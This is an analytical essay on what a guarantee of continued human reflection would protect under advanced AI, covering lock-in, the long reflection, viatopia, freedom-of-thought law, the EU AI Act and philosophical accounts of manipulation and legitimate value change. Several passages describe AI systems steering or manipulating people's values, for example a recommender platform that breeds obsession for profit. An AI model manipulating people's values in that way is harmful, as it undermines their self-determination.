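# What Counts as Preserved Human Deliberation: Specifying a Guarantee of Continued Reflection

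## The proposal to guarantee continued human reflection

A guarantee of continued reflection is a binding commitment that human beings will stay able to reflect on their values and revise them. The idea comes from philosophers who study the long-term future of humanity, especially those who expect advanced artificial intelligence to change society faster than any earlier technology did. They suspect that people today are wrong about some important moral questions, as earlier generations were, and they want later people to be able to find and correct the mistakes. They do not claim to know what the best future would be.

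### Lock-in, and why AI might make it last

The proposal responds to the danger of lock-in, a state in which values or institutions have become very hard or impossible to change. *What is lock in* records a broad definition, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. The physicist Jess Riedel's narrower definition requires a world order with advanced AI and a single decision-making agency at the top whose values never change. The broad definition covers good properties as well as bad ones, so a permanent end to slavery would be a lock-in, and so would a guarantee of continued reflection that nobody could repeal.

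The usual case against lock-in rests on moral history. In a 2018 interview excerpted in *Quotes about the long reflection* (MichaelA, 2020), the philosopher William MacAskill gave the example of Aristotle, who was brilliant, morally serious and ahead of his time on many questions, yet defended slavery. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar point about the 1960s. If engineers had trained advanced AI systems then, the systems would have carried that decade's moral defects, and many people at the time would have seen nothing to fix. Anyone who thinks present values contain comparable errors has a reason not to make them permanent. Someone confident in her values has much less reason, but the guarantee would bind her too.

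Past regimes have sought permanence and failed, partly because they depended on people. Soldiers desert, officials change sides, and children reject what their parents taught them. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes how AI could remove these dependencies. Constitutions and scriptures have helped institutions survive for centuries because people can copy a text without altering it. A government could similarly copy a whole workforce by saving a snapshot of a perfectly loyal AI model and replacing its staff with fresh copies. It could also use AI surveillance to identify dissenters. Two states could bind their automated armies to a treaty that would still be enforced after both states came to regret it. A religious believer could use some future technology to make his own beliefs much harder to change, never undo this, and modify his children's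 beliefs as well.

Some of these mechanisms are closer to being available than others. Governments already use AI for video surveillance, and researchers are testing AI lie detectors. But the loyal workforce depends on its builders being able to reliably set an AI system's values, and MacAskill and Moorhouse note that there is no widely agreed solution to that problem. Even if the builders failed, a powerful system might entrench values nobody intended.

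Lock-in may also happen without a tyrant. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which users, AI systems and institutions keep adjusting to one another. Under some conditions, the users' values converge on a consensus that is worse for most or all of the groups in the population. The risk of lock-in grows when the population helps make the norms everyone adapts to, and the resulting loop may be harder to escape than one person's fixed habits. A theorem about a model is weak evidence about any real society, but it does show that a rule prohibiting only coercion could miss one route to lock-in.

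Another concern is speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI that can do research to push a century of technological progress into less than a decade, a forecast that many experts would dispute. Human thought and institutions would not speed up to match. They compare this to a version of 1925 to 2025 with all the same technology, but in which people were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If events had run ten times faster, the Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision forced within twenty-four hours would have been much riskier. People who accept the forecast have a reason to protect time for reflection in advance, though the worry about copying values into loyal machines would apply at any speed.

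### The long reflection and viatopia

The best-known proposal for avoiding a premature commitment is the long reflection, an extended period in which humanity works out what is valuable before it takes irreversible steps. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord makes it the second stage of a three-stage plan. Humanity first reduces the risk of extinction and comparable disasters to a very low level, then reflects, then fulfils its potential. Ord suggests centuries or more for the reflection, and the EA Forum Wiki's *Long reflection* lists other estimates as long as "thousands or millions of years". Critics object that making the world safe enough for the long reflection would already take many irreversible decisions.

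In the passages that MichaelA reproduces, Ord compares the period of reflection to the Renaissance, a project that spanned several centuries and many fields while ordinary life carried on. People would not need a final answer before acting, but they would need enough confidence in the broad shape of their aim before each step that could fix a large part of the future. His guiding principle is to minimise lock-in, and an endnote draws the odd conclusion that this minimisation might be the only thing worth locking in. For dangerous options, he then suggests the softer measures of delaying them or requiring a large supermajority. When an interviewer asked whether the reflection would turn into politics, Ord replied that it should aim at views which people in a thousand years could be expected to share, and he admitted that present political debate falls well short of this.

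This account covers pace and safeguards at some length but includes little about who does the reflecting, or with what help. MacAskill said more about both in 2018, though not consistently. In one interview he imagined ten billion people debating for ten thousand years, with far more intelligence at their disposal than people have now, and he called higher IQ "strictly good", other things being equal. In another he wanted AI systems to do moral philosophy, supply arguments and perhaps create instructive new moral experiences, while humans kept the judgement about right and wrong, or perhaps passed it to AI systems gradually over a very long period. He thought it reckless to tell obedient AI systems to find out what is right and then do it, because that would immediately hand them the task of deciding what is valuable. He also suggested a different scheme, in which each person alive gets a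 ten-billionth of the universe and may trade it afterwards. He thought this would turn out fairly well, but that if there is a correct moral view, many of the owners might miss it.

A mass debate among enhanced people, a human jury with AI counsel and ten billion private estates would all leave somebody able to reflect, but they would need very different laws. Later writers did little to settle the matter. One forum reader asked how everyone could take part, and how to stop a few people from acting alone in the meantime. MichaelA answered that not everyone needs to take part, and that he doubted anyone had a detailed answer to the second question. For existing models of institutional design, *Long Reflection Reading List* (Aldred, 2024) mostly refers readers to encyclopedia entries on the United States Constitution, the United Nations and a few treaties. Aldred also reports the view of the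 researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt that reflection may never be a distinct phase and may instead continue into the deep future, taking up new and perhaps local questions as they arise.

MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) puts more weight on free choice among ways of living. He later summarized the core of its "morally exploratory world" as individuals freely choosing which society to join, with the best societies winning out over time. Everyone does the selecting by moving between societies, but the proposal does not specify what happens to people whose upbringing has made them unable to want to move.

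MacAskill's most recent proposal, in *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), is a broader goal he calls "viatopia", an intermediate state in which a society is well placed to reach a future close to the best possible, even if nobody can yet say what that future would look like. He contrasts it with utopianism, which picks an ideal end-state in advance, and with solving urgent problems one at a time, which gives no way to rank them when many arrive together. The long reflection becomes one candidate for viatopia among several, and it need not take long, because superintelligent AI could do so much thinking so quickly. A footnote defines a viatopia as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. "Best feasible" means the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, judged from today, and the probabilities are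 those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign.

MacAskill includes reflection in a provisional list of conditions that might help a society to steer. The list includes keeping a wide variety of futures possible, cultivating people's ability and motivation to reflect on their values, arranging collective deliberation so that better arguments win out over time, and keeping these structures stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. The summary of his interview with Wiblin (2026), in *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, lists open questions: how widely to distribute power, whether humans, AIs or future generations should hold it, when to take the major decisions and by what process. He leans towards wide distribution, arguing that people with total power meet less of the resistance from others that makes people rethink.

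### What an enforcer would have to ask

Almost nobody would vote against a guarantee of continued human reflection, but the agreement would last only until someone had to apply it. A liberal can read it as freedom of thought, a bishop as freedom of conscience, and an enthusiast for brain implants as permission to improve the brain. Wei Dai, who writes often on AI and philosophy, made a similar point in reply to MacAskill's essay. He wrote that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, and that the great majority seem to lack both the raw capacity and the philosophical tradition to reflect well. He saw no solution without a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that was convincing enough for everyone to end up accepting it. His low opinion of most people's reflection could itself be disputed, which would be another example of the disagreement he describes.

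Suppose a court had to hear complaints under the sentence. Before it could rule on any of them it would need answers to at least these questions:

- Who are the "human beings"? The promise might cover each person, most people, or humanity taken as a whole. It might or might not cover someone whose mind has changed a great deal through technology.
- What must a person have in order to be "able"? Freedom from punishment is one answer and a working capacity for judgement is another. A stricter court might want evidence that people do sometimes reconsider, or that their reconsidering affects anything.
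- Which influences spoil a revision? A good argument does not, and a drug in the water supply presumably does. Schooling, advertising and a very persuasive AI system lie somewhere in between.
- May people alter their own minds, and may they do it irreversibly, like the believer who makes himself hard to persuade? May they do it to their children?
- How much may people lean on AI advice before the reflection stops being theirs?
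- How many different ways of living and thinking must people be able to encounter?
- Does a people that must keep pace with ruthless rivals, or go under, still count as able to revise its values?
- If a majority decides after long thought to abolish the guarantee, does the court enforce their decision or the guarantee?
- Who appoints the court, and to whom does anyone complain about it?

The question about abolition arises for Ord's endnote. MacAskill describes a kind of arrangement that might answer it, which he calls "lock-out". In an interview transcript that 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, published in April 2026, he uses the term for locking in a deliberately open-ended process. His model is the United States Constitution, at least in its ideal form, and his example of a new lock-out is a ban on settling other star systems before 2100. When Wiblin suggested that this means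 making some things easy to lock in and others hard, MacAskill agreed that there is a tension. Any effective guarantee takes some options away from later people, and whoever writes it has to specify which ones.

### Judging the route or judging the result

Answers to the court's questions tend to use one of two kinds of test. A procedural standard tests how a person reached a view, while a substantive standard tests the view itself. Suppose that Aristotle heard the best objections to slavery available to him, thought about them honestly, and went on defending it, and that one of his neighbours came to oppose it because someone had secretly given him a drug with that effect. Under a procedural standard, Aristotle passes and the neighbour fails. Under a substantive standard, the results are reversed if slavery is wrong.

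Defenders of continued reflection have reason to prefer procedural standards, since they start by admitting that nobody yet knows all the right answers, but they don't always keep to those standards. MacAskill's definition of viatopia rates a society by the value of the future it can expect, which is a test of results. However, he counts a society's whole history as part of the outcome, so the definition leaves room for the view that a benevolent dictatorship spoils any future. His hope that better arguments will win is harder to classify, because "better" might mean only that an argument survives open criticism, or it might mean that the argument leads to the truth. The second meaning requires somebody to know roughly what the truth is.

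### Four societies that make the same promise

Suppose that, some generations after the arrival of advanced AI, four societies each have the sentence in their constitution, and each government claims to follow it.

Society A bans enhancement, meaning any lasting intervention that raises a person's mental capacities or alters their motivation beyond what it would otherwise be. It also bans AI advice on moral and political questions. People argue in schools, newspapers and assemblies much as they did in the twentieth century, and they take years over matters that an AI system could set out in an afternoon. The police prosecute citizens who try to buy implants abroad. The government says its citizens' reflection is unmistakably human.

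In Society B, people enhance themselves by choice. Nobody may impose a change on another adult, and before each change a clinic must obtain consent from the person as he or she is on that day. Many citizens have had dozens of changes, and officials can produce a consent form for each one. These citizens remember more and reason faster than their grandparents, and some of what moved their grandparents no longer moves them.

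Members of Society C have the minds they were born with, and everyone consults an AI before judging a moral question, though no law requires it. The AI sets out considerations on several sides and gives its opinion when asked, and people are free to reject that opinion. Over the years they have done so less and less often. Some can explain the reasons for their views, and others say that the AI has a better record than they do.

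Society D lives by inherited religious authority. Parents and clergy teach scripture, and on disputed questions the faithful accept the ruling of recognised interpreters. The tradition contains centuries of careful argument, and the interpreters have reversed themselves on serious matters, usually over several generations. Members study, question their teachers and examine their consciences, and they regard this as deeper reflection than an unguided individual could manage. Children hear little about other ways of life before they grow up. Adults may leave, and a few do.

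## What is protected: freedom, ability, practice or influence

Read literally, the promise that human beings will stay able to reflect on their values and revise them probably protects only their freedom to do so and their knowledge of how. It doesn't require that they ever do it, just as a swimmer is still able to swim while she sits on the beach. Read for its purpose, the promise also covers practice and influence. Its proponents want later people to find and correct today's moral mistakes, which requires people who actually reconsider their values and a society that responds when they do.

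So the promise could protect people's freedom to deliberate, their ability to do it well, the practice itself, or the influence of the results. A society could lose any one of these and keep the other three.

### Four conditions an inspector could check

An enforcer can use a condition only if there is some way to find out whether it holds. Imagine an inspector who visits a society every few years with these definitions:

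- Freedom: nobody punishes people for their thoughts, forces them to disclose those thoughts, or changes them by unacceptable means. The inspector looks for someone who interferes. She reads the criminal code, prosecution files, and the records of clinics, schools and media companies.
- Ability: given a question of value, the relevant information and enough time, people can give reasons for their view, understand a serious objection, and change the view if the objection persuades them. The inspector puts unfamiliar questions to a random sample and sees how they cope.
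- Practice: people do deliberate about questions of value, at or above some minimum rate. The inspector estimates how many spent time on such a question in the past year, alone or in company, without having settled the answer beforehand.
- Influence: what happens depends on what people conclude. The inspector takes a set of past decisions and asks whether each would have gone differently if deliberation had come out differently.

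All of these need a further choice before anyone can apply them. Ability needs a pass mark, and a mark based on today's average might be too low if later questions are harder. The OECD measures adults' literacy and problem-solving through household surveys, but there is no agreed test of moral reasoning. Influence requires a judgement about what would have happened otherwise. The best evidence is probably a case where the public changed its mind and the law followed against the wishes of officials, though such cases may be rare even in a healthy society.

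### Losing one condition and keeping the rest

People can have the freedom to deliberate, practice it regularly and influence decisions, yet lack the ability to do it well. In a hypothetical town, residents meet every month to debate common affairs. Nobody interferes with them, attendance is high, and their votes become law. But their grandparents began leaving difficult arguments to machines, and the residents can no longer follow a line of reasoning past its second step. They side with whoever spoke last, reverse themselves the next month, and cannot explain either vote. A guarantee that covered only freedom would leave them free to learn again, but they may be unable to tell that they have lost anything, and there may be nobody left to teach them.

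In another country everyone is highly educated, and any thousand citizens can force a binding review of any law. Nobody has asked for a review in sixty years. Perhaps the citizens once thought hard about their laws and remain content, or perhaps they stopped thinking about them. Ability and influence are both claims about what would happen if people deliberated, so in principle both can hold where nobody deliberates. They probably wouldn't hold for long, because people lose skills they don't use, and a review procedure that nobody has used for sixty years may have stopped working without anyone noticing. Even a drafter who cares only about ability and influence therefore has a reason to want some practice, as evidence that the other two still exist.

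The missing condition may also be influence. The members of a lively seminar are free and skilled, and they often change their minds, but the government never acts on their conclusions. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a similar case on a larger scale, in which automated armies go on enforcing a treaty after both peoples have reflected and come to regret it. The seminar's members can still change how they live, so a drafter should say whether influence means control over one's own life or a say in common decisions. Control over one's own life might satisfy someone who mainly wants freedom of conscience, but it would do little about lock-in.

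The hardest case to detect is a population whose debates determine its laws but are steered. The citizens argue well and often, and parliament enacts whatever their assemblies decide, but a small office chooses which arguments each citizen meets first and in whose voice. The influence test does not detect this because it examines only the link between the citizens' conclusions and the laws, which is intact, while the office affects how citizens reach those conclusions. The inspector's ability test may not detect it either, since citizens can reason well about an unfamiliar question that the office has not touched. Only the freedom test could reveal the problem, and only if the inspector has a theory, itself disputed, of which influences are unacceptable.

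Real societies will rarely fail this clearly. In Society D, whose members live by inherited religious authority, study and self-examination are common and the interpreters are plainly skilled. But the interpreters have almost all the influence over doctrine, and the inspector would have to decide whether raising children with little knowledge of other ways of life counts as interference or merely as upbringing.

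### How existing law specifies the promise

Lawyers have worked on a related problem since the 1940s. Article 18 of the United Nations' *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights* (1966) gives everyone a right to freedom of thought, conscience and religion, and article 19 gives everyone "the right to hold opinions without interference". The treaty has been in force since 1976 and has 175 parties, according to the encyclopedia article *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*. States may limit speech for reasons such as public order, but they may never interfere with thought, even in an emergency. Both articles protect freedom in the inspector's sense. Article 25 covers influence by giving citizens a right to take part in public affairs. No article obliges adults to reflect.

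The right to freedom of thought is very strong, but its content is unclear. In *Freedom of thought* (2021), Ahmed Shaheed, an independent expert then serving as the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, made what he called the first attempt within the UN system to set it out comprehensively. He found the right in more than a hundred national constitutions, though with inconsistent wording, and noted that international law does not define "thought". The Human Rights Committee, which hears complaints under the Covenant, had usually decided freedom of thought cases under other rights. The one possible exception concerned a South Korean prisoner whom the authorities had treated harshly for refusing to renounce his supposed communist views. In their *Nordic-Baltic Statement on freedom of religion and belief* (2021), eight governments agreed with Shaheed that the right's scope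 and content remain underdeveloped.

Shaheed proposed four attributes of freedom of thought: people need not reveal their thoughts, nobody may punish them for their thoughts, nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means, and the state should foster an enabling environment for thinking. He divided impermissible alteration into coercion, direct modification of the brain without free and informed consent, and manipulation. The Covenant's drafters did not want the ban on coercion to cover moral or intellectual persuasion, so assessors have to distinguish persuasion from coercion. For manipulation, Shaheed suggested asking whether the person consented, whether a reasonable person would have noticed the influence, whether the influencer exploited unequal power, and whether harm resulted. An assessor could start with these questions, but Shaheed did not rank them and expected their weight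 to vary by case. Unequal power would count for more when a company filters what children see, and harm would count for more between parent and child.

Ability comes into the law through the enabling environment, but views differ on whether states must develop it. Humanist organisations told Shaheed that thinking is a skill which people must learn and have the chance to develop. Others based the idea on related rights, such as the rights to education and information. The Human Rights Committee had, for example, upheld a claimant's request for Kyrgyzstan's death-penalty statistics partly on the grounds of freedom of thought and expression. Some scholars deny that the right obliges a state to make people capable of thinking. Others fear that, under such an obligation, a government with the power to define ideal conditions for free thought could use it to justify propaganda and re-education.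 This objection applies to any specification that includes ability. Officials in the American South once used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, so a careful drafter would oblige the state to support people's ability but never make ability a condition for having a say.

The treaty that comes closest to the promise is the framework convention on AI from the Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of 46 European states that is separate from the European Union. Article 5(2) requires measures that seek to protect people's fair chance to join in public debate and "their ability to freely form opinions", a phrase that combines ability with freedom. The explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024) separates two assumptions behind democracy: agency, the capacity to form an opinion and act on it, and influence, the "capacity to affect decisions made on their behalf".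 This is official support for treating influence as distinct. But the examples of suitable measures are cybersecurity against foreign meddling in elections and action against misinformation, which would protect people from interference but do little for those who had forgotten how to argue. The only provision for skill is a general duty, in article 20, to promote digital literacy.

Article 19 of the convention addresses practice. Each state must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI are duly considered through public discussion and consultation, as appropriate. The duty falls on governments and covers only AI, and its qualifying words would make a breach hard to prove. But it at least requires that a discussion happen.

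The convention is weaker than its wording suggests. It excludes national defence and exempts activities that protect national security, provided that these respect international law and democratic institutions. States may choose how to deal with private companies. According to the explanatory report, which is not an authoritative interpretation, article 5 neither creates nor extends any human-rights standard. The treaty was also not in force in October 2026. Entry into force takes five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe members (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories. Only the EU, which is not a member, had ratified, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced that May. Until the treaty enters into force, signatories have a duty not to defeat its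 purpose. Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls a treaty in this condition "expressive hard law", meaning that it is binding in form but mostly serves as a signal. Even after the treaty enters into force, its conference of parties will be able to interpret it and review states' reports but will not be a court.

The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to private companies in Europe through its AI Act. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025) describes the Act as the first comprehensive regulation of AI. It came into force on 1 August 2024, and its list of banned practices has applied since February 2025. Under the relevant ban, Article 5(1)(a), a complainant has to show that an AI system used subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect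 of "materially distorting the behaviour" of a person or group by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The techniques must also have led people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken, in a way that caused or was reasonably likely to cause significant harm.

The word "ability" appears in the ban too, but it refers to a single decision that somebody else has distorted, so the ban protects freedom. The protection is also narrow. The office that steers a population towards sensible laws would be hard to convict, because its lawyers could argue that it had caused no significant harm. Shaheed recorded a view that leads to the opposite verdict, on which influence that undermines rational decision-making may violate freedom of thought "even if the desired result is a commonly held good". The Act also regulates behaviour, so a system that gradually changed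 what people cared about might never produce the single distorted decision that a complaint requires. Fines can reach 35 million euros or seven per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and no other text discussed here provides for a penalty as large. Enforcement of the Act as a whole is at an early stage. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents and that civil-society groups were urging EU leaders to back full enforcement.

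In November 2025, UNESCO adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology, meaning devices that read or alter activity in the nervous system. It calls for explicit consent, protection of freedom of thought and mental privacy, and special care with children, whose brains are still developing. The recommendation mainly protects freedom, against the kind of interference that Shaheed called modification. It does not bind states, but they are supposed to put it before their own authorities and report on what they have done.

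The law has done more to protect freedom than ability, practice or influence, which may have more to do with how courts work than with philosophy. Courts work best when there is a victim, a wrongdoer and an act, and interference with someone's freedom usually involves all three. When a population slowly loses the skill of arguing, there may be no defendant, and when citizens stop deliberating, the only people to accuse are the citizens themselves. Politicians have shown some concern for influence. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133 for a resolution under which AI should not replace human political responsibility or lead to purely automated political decisions. The resolution is not law, and "purely automated" would not cover a minister who signs whatever the system recommends.

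### Can a guarantee require people to reflect?

Most readers will object to protecting the practice of reflection by making it compulsory. The South Korean prisoner's case shows why, since officials who demand that a man reconsider his convictions usually have a conclusion in mind. Shaheed reported that religious or ideological instruction was mandatory in all or most state-funded schools, with no secular alternative, in at least 32 states. Pupils there spend many hours on questions of value, but it would be a mistake to count those hours as reflection.

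Any rule that each person must reflect also cannot be enforced without breaking the freedom condition, at least for private reflection. Someone sitting silently in a garden may be rethinking her life or thinking about lunch, and an inspector can find out only by asking. Requiring her to answer would violate her right not to reveal her thoughts.

Compulsion can sometimes be compatible with deliberation. Courts in several countries summon citizens to juries and require them to deliberate, and judges may send a divided jury back to try again. Few people regard this as an attack on freedom of thought. The duty is short, the discussion is confidential, the case concerns someone else's conduct, and a juror may disagree with the other eleven without giving the judge a reason. Compulsory schooling lasts longer, but most societies accept it for children because it builds an ability they will need.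 A national jury on questions of value could also protect confidentiality and the right to dissent, but jurors would have to discuss their own deepest convictions. Some people would object on grounds of conscience, and those who think it wrong to debate their faith would have a serious complaint.

A drafter could avoid most of these problems by placing the duty on institutions. For example, a rule could require governments to hold assemblies on major questions, invite people by lot, pay them for their time and let anyone decline. This would extend the convention's duty of public discussion to more subjects, with fewer escape clauses. Its weakness is that a government could comply even if nobody attended the assemblies.

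Another rule would not oblige anyone to deliberate, but would deny legal effect to certain steps, such as an irreversible treaty, unless a sufficiently large and varied group of people had debated them first. Supporters of a step would then have a motive to persuade others to take part. Opponents could stay away to block it, so the rule would need some remedy for boycotts, and years of delay could be harmful if a treaty were urgent. The rule also wouldn't correct mistakes that need no new decision, such as an old injustice that persists because nobody raises it.

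Both rules treat practice as a feature of a society, which fits MichaelA's remark that not everyone needs to take part in a long reflection. Neither rule specifies how many people are enough. If one citizen in a hundred does all the reconsidering and the rest go along with the results, the society begins to resemble Society D, with volunteers in place of the interpreters. Choosing people by lot reduces the resemblance, though those who agree to take part will still differ from those who refuse.

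A minimum rate of participation could still be useful if falling below it led to an inquiry and never to a penalty. The inspector would ask people why they stay away. If they stay away because the assemblies change nothing, they lack influence, and if it is because they can't follow the discussion, they lack ability. Some would tell her that they have thought the matter through and are content, and she would have no way to be sure of this and no grounds to press them.

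## When a change of belief or value is legitimate

A citizen who tells an inspector that she has thought things through and is content may be right, but she would give the same answers if somebody had made her content without her noticing. To tell reflection from corruption, an enforcer needs an account of legitimate change, meaning a change of belief or value that came about in an acceptable way, whatever the new belief or value is.

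### Values that can change, for better or worse reasons

In *The Value Change Problem*, a 2023 series of online essays, the AI safety researcher Nora Ammann argues that human values are malleable, that some changes in them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect how people's values change. Developers therefore have to avoid both causing illegitimate changes and blocking legitimate ones.

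Ammann argues in *1. Premise one* (Ammann, 2023) that human values are malleable. People may replace a value, as a meat-eater does who comes to think that animals matter morally. They may add compassion to the courage they already value, or refine their idea of honesty so that it rules out misleading people as well as lying to them. Ammann counts these as real changes only if the person could have gone another way. For example, a child who hates violence might become a pacifist or might decide that only a strong state can keep the peace, so the early feeling does not settle the later view. If limited to one argument, Ammann would say that nobody starts life with a complete picture of the world. People meet situations they have never considered, and they must sometimes form a new value to take a stand on them.

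One reader objected that only instrumental values change, and that people have deeper ones they would never want to lose. For example, someone who loses interest in a yellow box on learning that it holds no chocolates still likes chocolates. The objection matters less for a guarantee than for a theory of the mind, because real people are confused about which of their values are the deep ones, as the same reader admitted, and they need protection while they find out.

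Ammann judges whether a change of values is legitimate by the process that produced it. The change also alters the standard by which the person judges it, so it is unclear how anyone could rate the new values themselves. Her examples all end with somebody loving jazz. Daniel suspects that he is missing something and spends weeks listening attentively until he comes to love it. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Ammann proposes that the cases differ in the degree of self-determination, meaning how far the person directed the process and could still slow, stop or redirect it. Finley's case is mixed. A video platform keeps recommending jazz clips until Finley becomes obsessed. Nobody forced Finley, but Finley never set out to explore jazz, and the platform chooses clips for profit and may encourage compulsive viewing.

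In a reply to her essays, one reader objected that people take on the values of every new social group they join, at first as a kind of mask, and hardly anyone minds. The same reader gave counterexamples to several possible rules for which changes are legitimate. If chemical interference with the brain makes a change illegitimate, antidepressants are suspect. If choosing to take a drug makes the resulting change legitimate, then so is a psychosis that the patient did not know the drug would cause. Requiring people to approve a change beforehand also fails, because they can approve a long chain of small changes that leads to a terrible outcome.

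Another reader compared some changes to crossing a hanging bridge, where stopping halfway is dangerous. A person might endorse such a change both now and after fuller reflection, even though they could not correct its course once it began. Ammann acknowledged the appeal of this argument but doubted that each person has a single idealized self whom anyone could consult. She accepted the drawback that her view would forbid pressing a button that magically made everyone in the world peaceful.

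A researcher on recommender systems proposed comparing a person's values with those she would have formed if the AI system had never acted. This would limit the damage a system could do, but the researcher conceded that it might also rule out good changes that only the system could have prompted.

The most serious objection concerns the values people start with. A reader noted that powerful people have caused much of past value change for their own ends, as when leaders stir up jingoism or employers teach staff to prize professional success for its own sake. Ammann agreed, replying that nobody escapes the local ideology and that people can only look for processes that sometimes push against its limits. But then other people partly shape the "self" in self-determination, and her criterion does not specify how much of this shaping is acceptable. She calls her account provisional and wants to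 apply it to parenting and education, which will be hard cases because a small child directs very little of her own upbringing.

### What manipulation is

Elsa's cult manipulates her, so a drafter might define legitimate change as change without manipulation, but that definition would rest on a term whose meaning philosophers dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) begins with Irving, who wants Tonya to do one thing when she plans to do another. Having failed to persuade her with reasons, he could charm her, exaggerate, make her feel guilty, nag, threaten to sulk, or undermine her trust in her own judgement so that she relies on his. People commonly call all of these manipulation, but it is hard to find anything they share.

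On one account, manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would fit this account if it worked as well as people imagine, but none of Irving's tactics completely stops Tonya from deliberating. A definition broad enough to cover every non-rational influence would include graphic warnings about smoking and even dressing up for a date. Other philosophers treat manipulation as trickery. Their model is Iago, who fills Othello with false beliefs and unwarranted suspicions, but a teenager who nags for a new phone tricks nobody. Still others treat manipulation as pressure that falls short of coercion, which fits the teenager but fits Iago badly. Defining it as either trickery or pressure covers more cases but doesn't explain why they belong together. *Interpersonal Manipulation* describes trickery as the most influential account and says it survived the counterexamples that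 seriously weakened its competitors, but rejects it.

Irving's tactics are also much milder than the manipulation that philosophers discuss in debates about free will, where someone reprograms all or most of a person's mental states. A guarantee has to cover both, because wholesale reprogramming could leave nobody able to complain, and ordinary tactics could do similar damage if somebody used them on millions of people for years.

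Influence can be manipulative even when some influence is unavoidable. A surgeon must describe an operation by either its survival rate or its death rate, and patients are more likely to agree when they hear the survival rate. A common defence of such mild influence is that the surgeon has to choose one, so choosing on purpose cannot be manipulative. The encyclopedia's counterexample is a crowded subway train. Passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The same objection applies to the office that steers a whole population by deciding which arguments each citizen meets first, even though arguments have to come in some order.

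### Responding to reasons

Without an agreed definition of manipulation, a court could test the change of belief or value itself. Under one possible test, a change is legitimate if the person made it because she recognized considerations that support it, and would not have made it if she had seen that those considerations were false or irrelevant. Someone who gives up meat after learning how farms treat animals passes this test. In related accounts of manipulation, Moti Gorin suggests that manipulative influence deliberately fails to track reasons, and Massimo Renzo suggests that it exploits a person's ability to act on reasons to make her act on them badly.

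The test fails when someone falls in love with a kind of music. Daniel had a reason to start listening to jazz, but no consideration made him love it. One evening the music moved him. He can say afterwards what he admires in it, but the same list would have had no effect on him a month earlier. Grief raises a similar problem. Suppose a man has chased promotion for ten years, then his daughter dies and he stops caring about rank. Nobody gave him an argument, and he had always known that children can die.

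A defender might reply that grief let the father see a reason that had been there all along, but the cult can likewise claim that its drugs let Elsa hear what is good in jazz. To accept the father's explanation and reject the cult's, a court would need its own view of which reasons are real, so its standard would be partly substantive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the related complaint that accounts like Renzo's are difficult to assess until someone specifies which kind of reasons matter (moral reasons, prudential reasons, reasons as the person sees them, or reasons as they objectively are).

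The test can also approve influence that it should rule out. In an example from the philosophical literature, a candidate fills his speeches with biblical references because he expects religious voters to take shared faith as a reason to vote for him. The voters make that inference. Their reasoning works properly, and he is exploiting it. If he is faking the faith, they are responding to a false reason, and a court could say that they fail the test. But if his faith is sincere and he expects it to distract them from his record, they are responding to a true consideration that he has made seem more important than it is.

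This test assumes that reasons exist independently of the person and that reasoning consists in detecting them. People who share that view will be comfortable with the test as long as they also trust the court to detect reasons accurately.

### Approval before the change

A court that does not want to rule on reasons could rely on the person's own judgment instead. Under the earlier-self test, a change is legitimate if the person would have agreed to it beforehand, had they been told accurately what would change and how. Elsa would presumably have refused the cult's drugs, so her change fails the test.

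Asking whether the earlier self would have approved the change fails as a test for religious conversion. Imagine an atheist who despises religion. During a bad year he walks into a church, has an experience he takes to be of God, and becomes devout. The day before, he would have refused this change with disgust. A man who defended slavery might equally have refused to become someone who opposed it, yet the guarantee exists to make such corrections possible. A defender of the test can ask the earlier self to approve only the process. The man who defended slavery might have agreed to hear the best objections to it without knowing that they would convince him. This version of the test is better, but the atheist would still have refused to seek out the experience, and the earlier self's answer now depends a good deal on who describes the process to him.

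Some changes are impossible to describe adequately beforehand. The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it changes a person fundamentally in ways that are hard or impossible to imagine in advance. Becoming a parent is a standard example, and immersion in an unfamiliar culture is another. A prospective parent can agree to take the risk, but she cannot judge the values she will have. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew describes facing this problem when deciding whether to adopt a child. He proposes treating himself as a collective of selves with different values, including his selves before and after becoming a parent. This is a method for making decisions, not a test of legitimacy, but it suggests that neither the earlier nor the later self should have a veto.

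Agnes Callard gives a more hopeful account of such changes, which she calls aspiration. An aspirant, like Daniel, pursues something before she can fully appreciate it. She acts on what Callard calls proleptic reasons, which rest on a partial, anticipatory grasp of its value. *The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard, 2018) uses this idea to answer a paradox. If a person's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already valued, but if they do not, the change is not her own doing. Callard answers that the values a person is trying to acquire can guide the steps she takes now.

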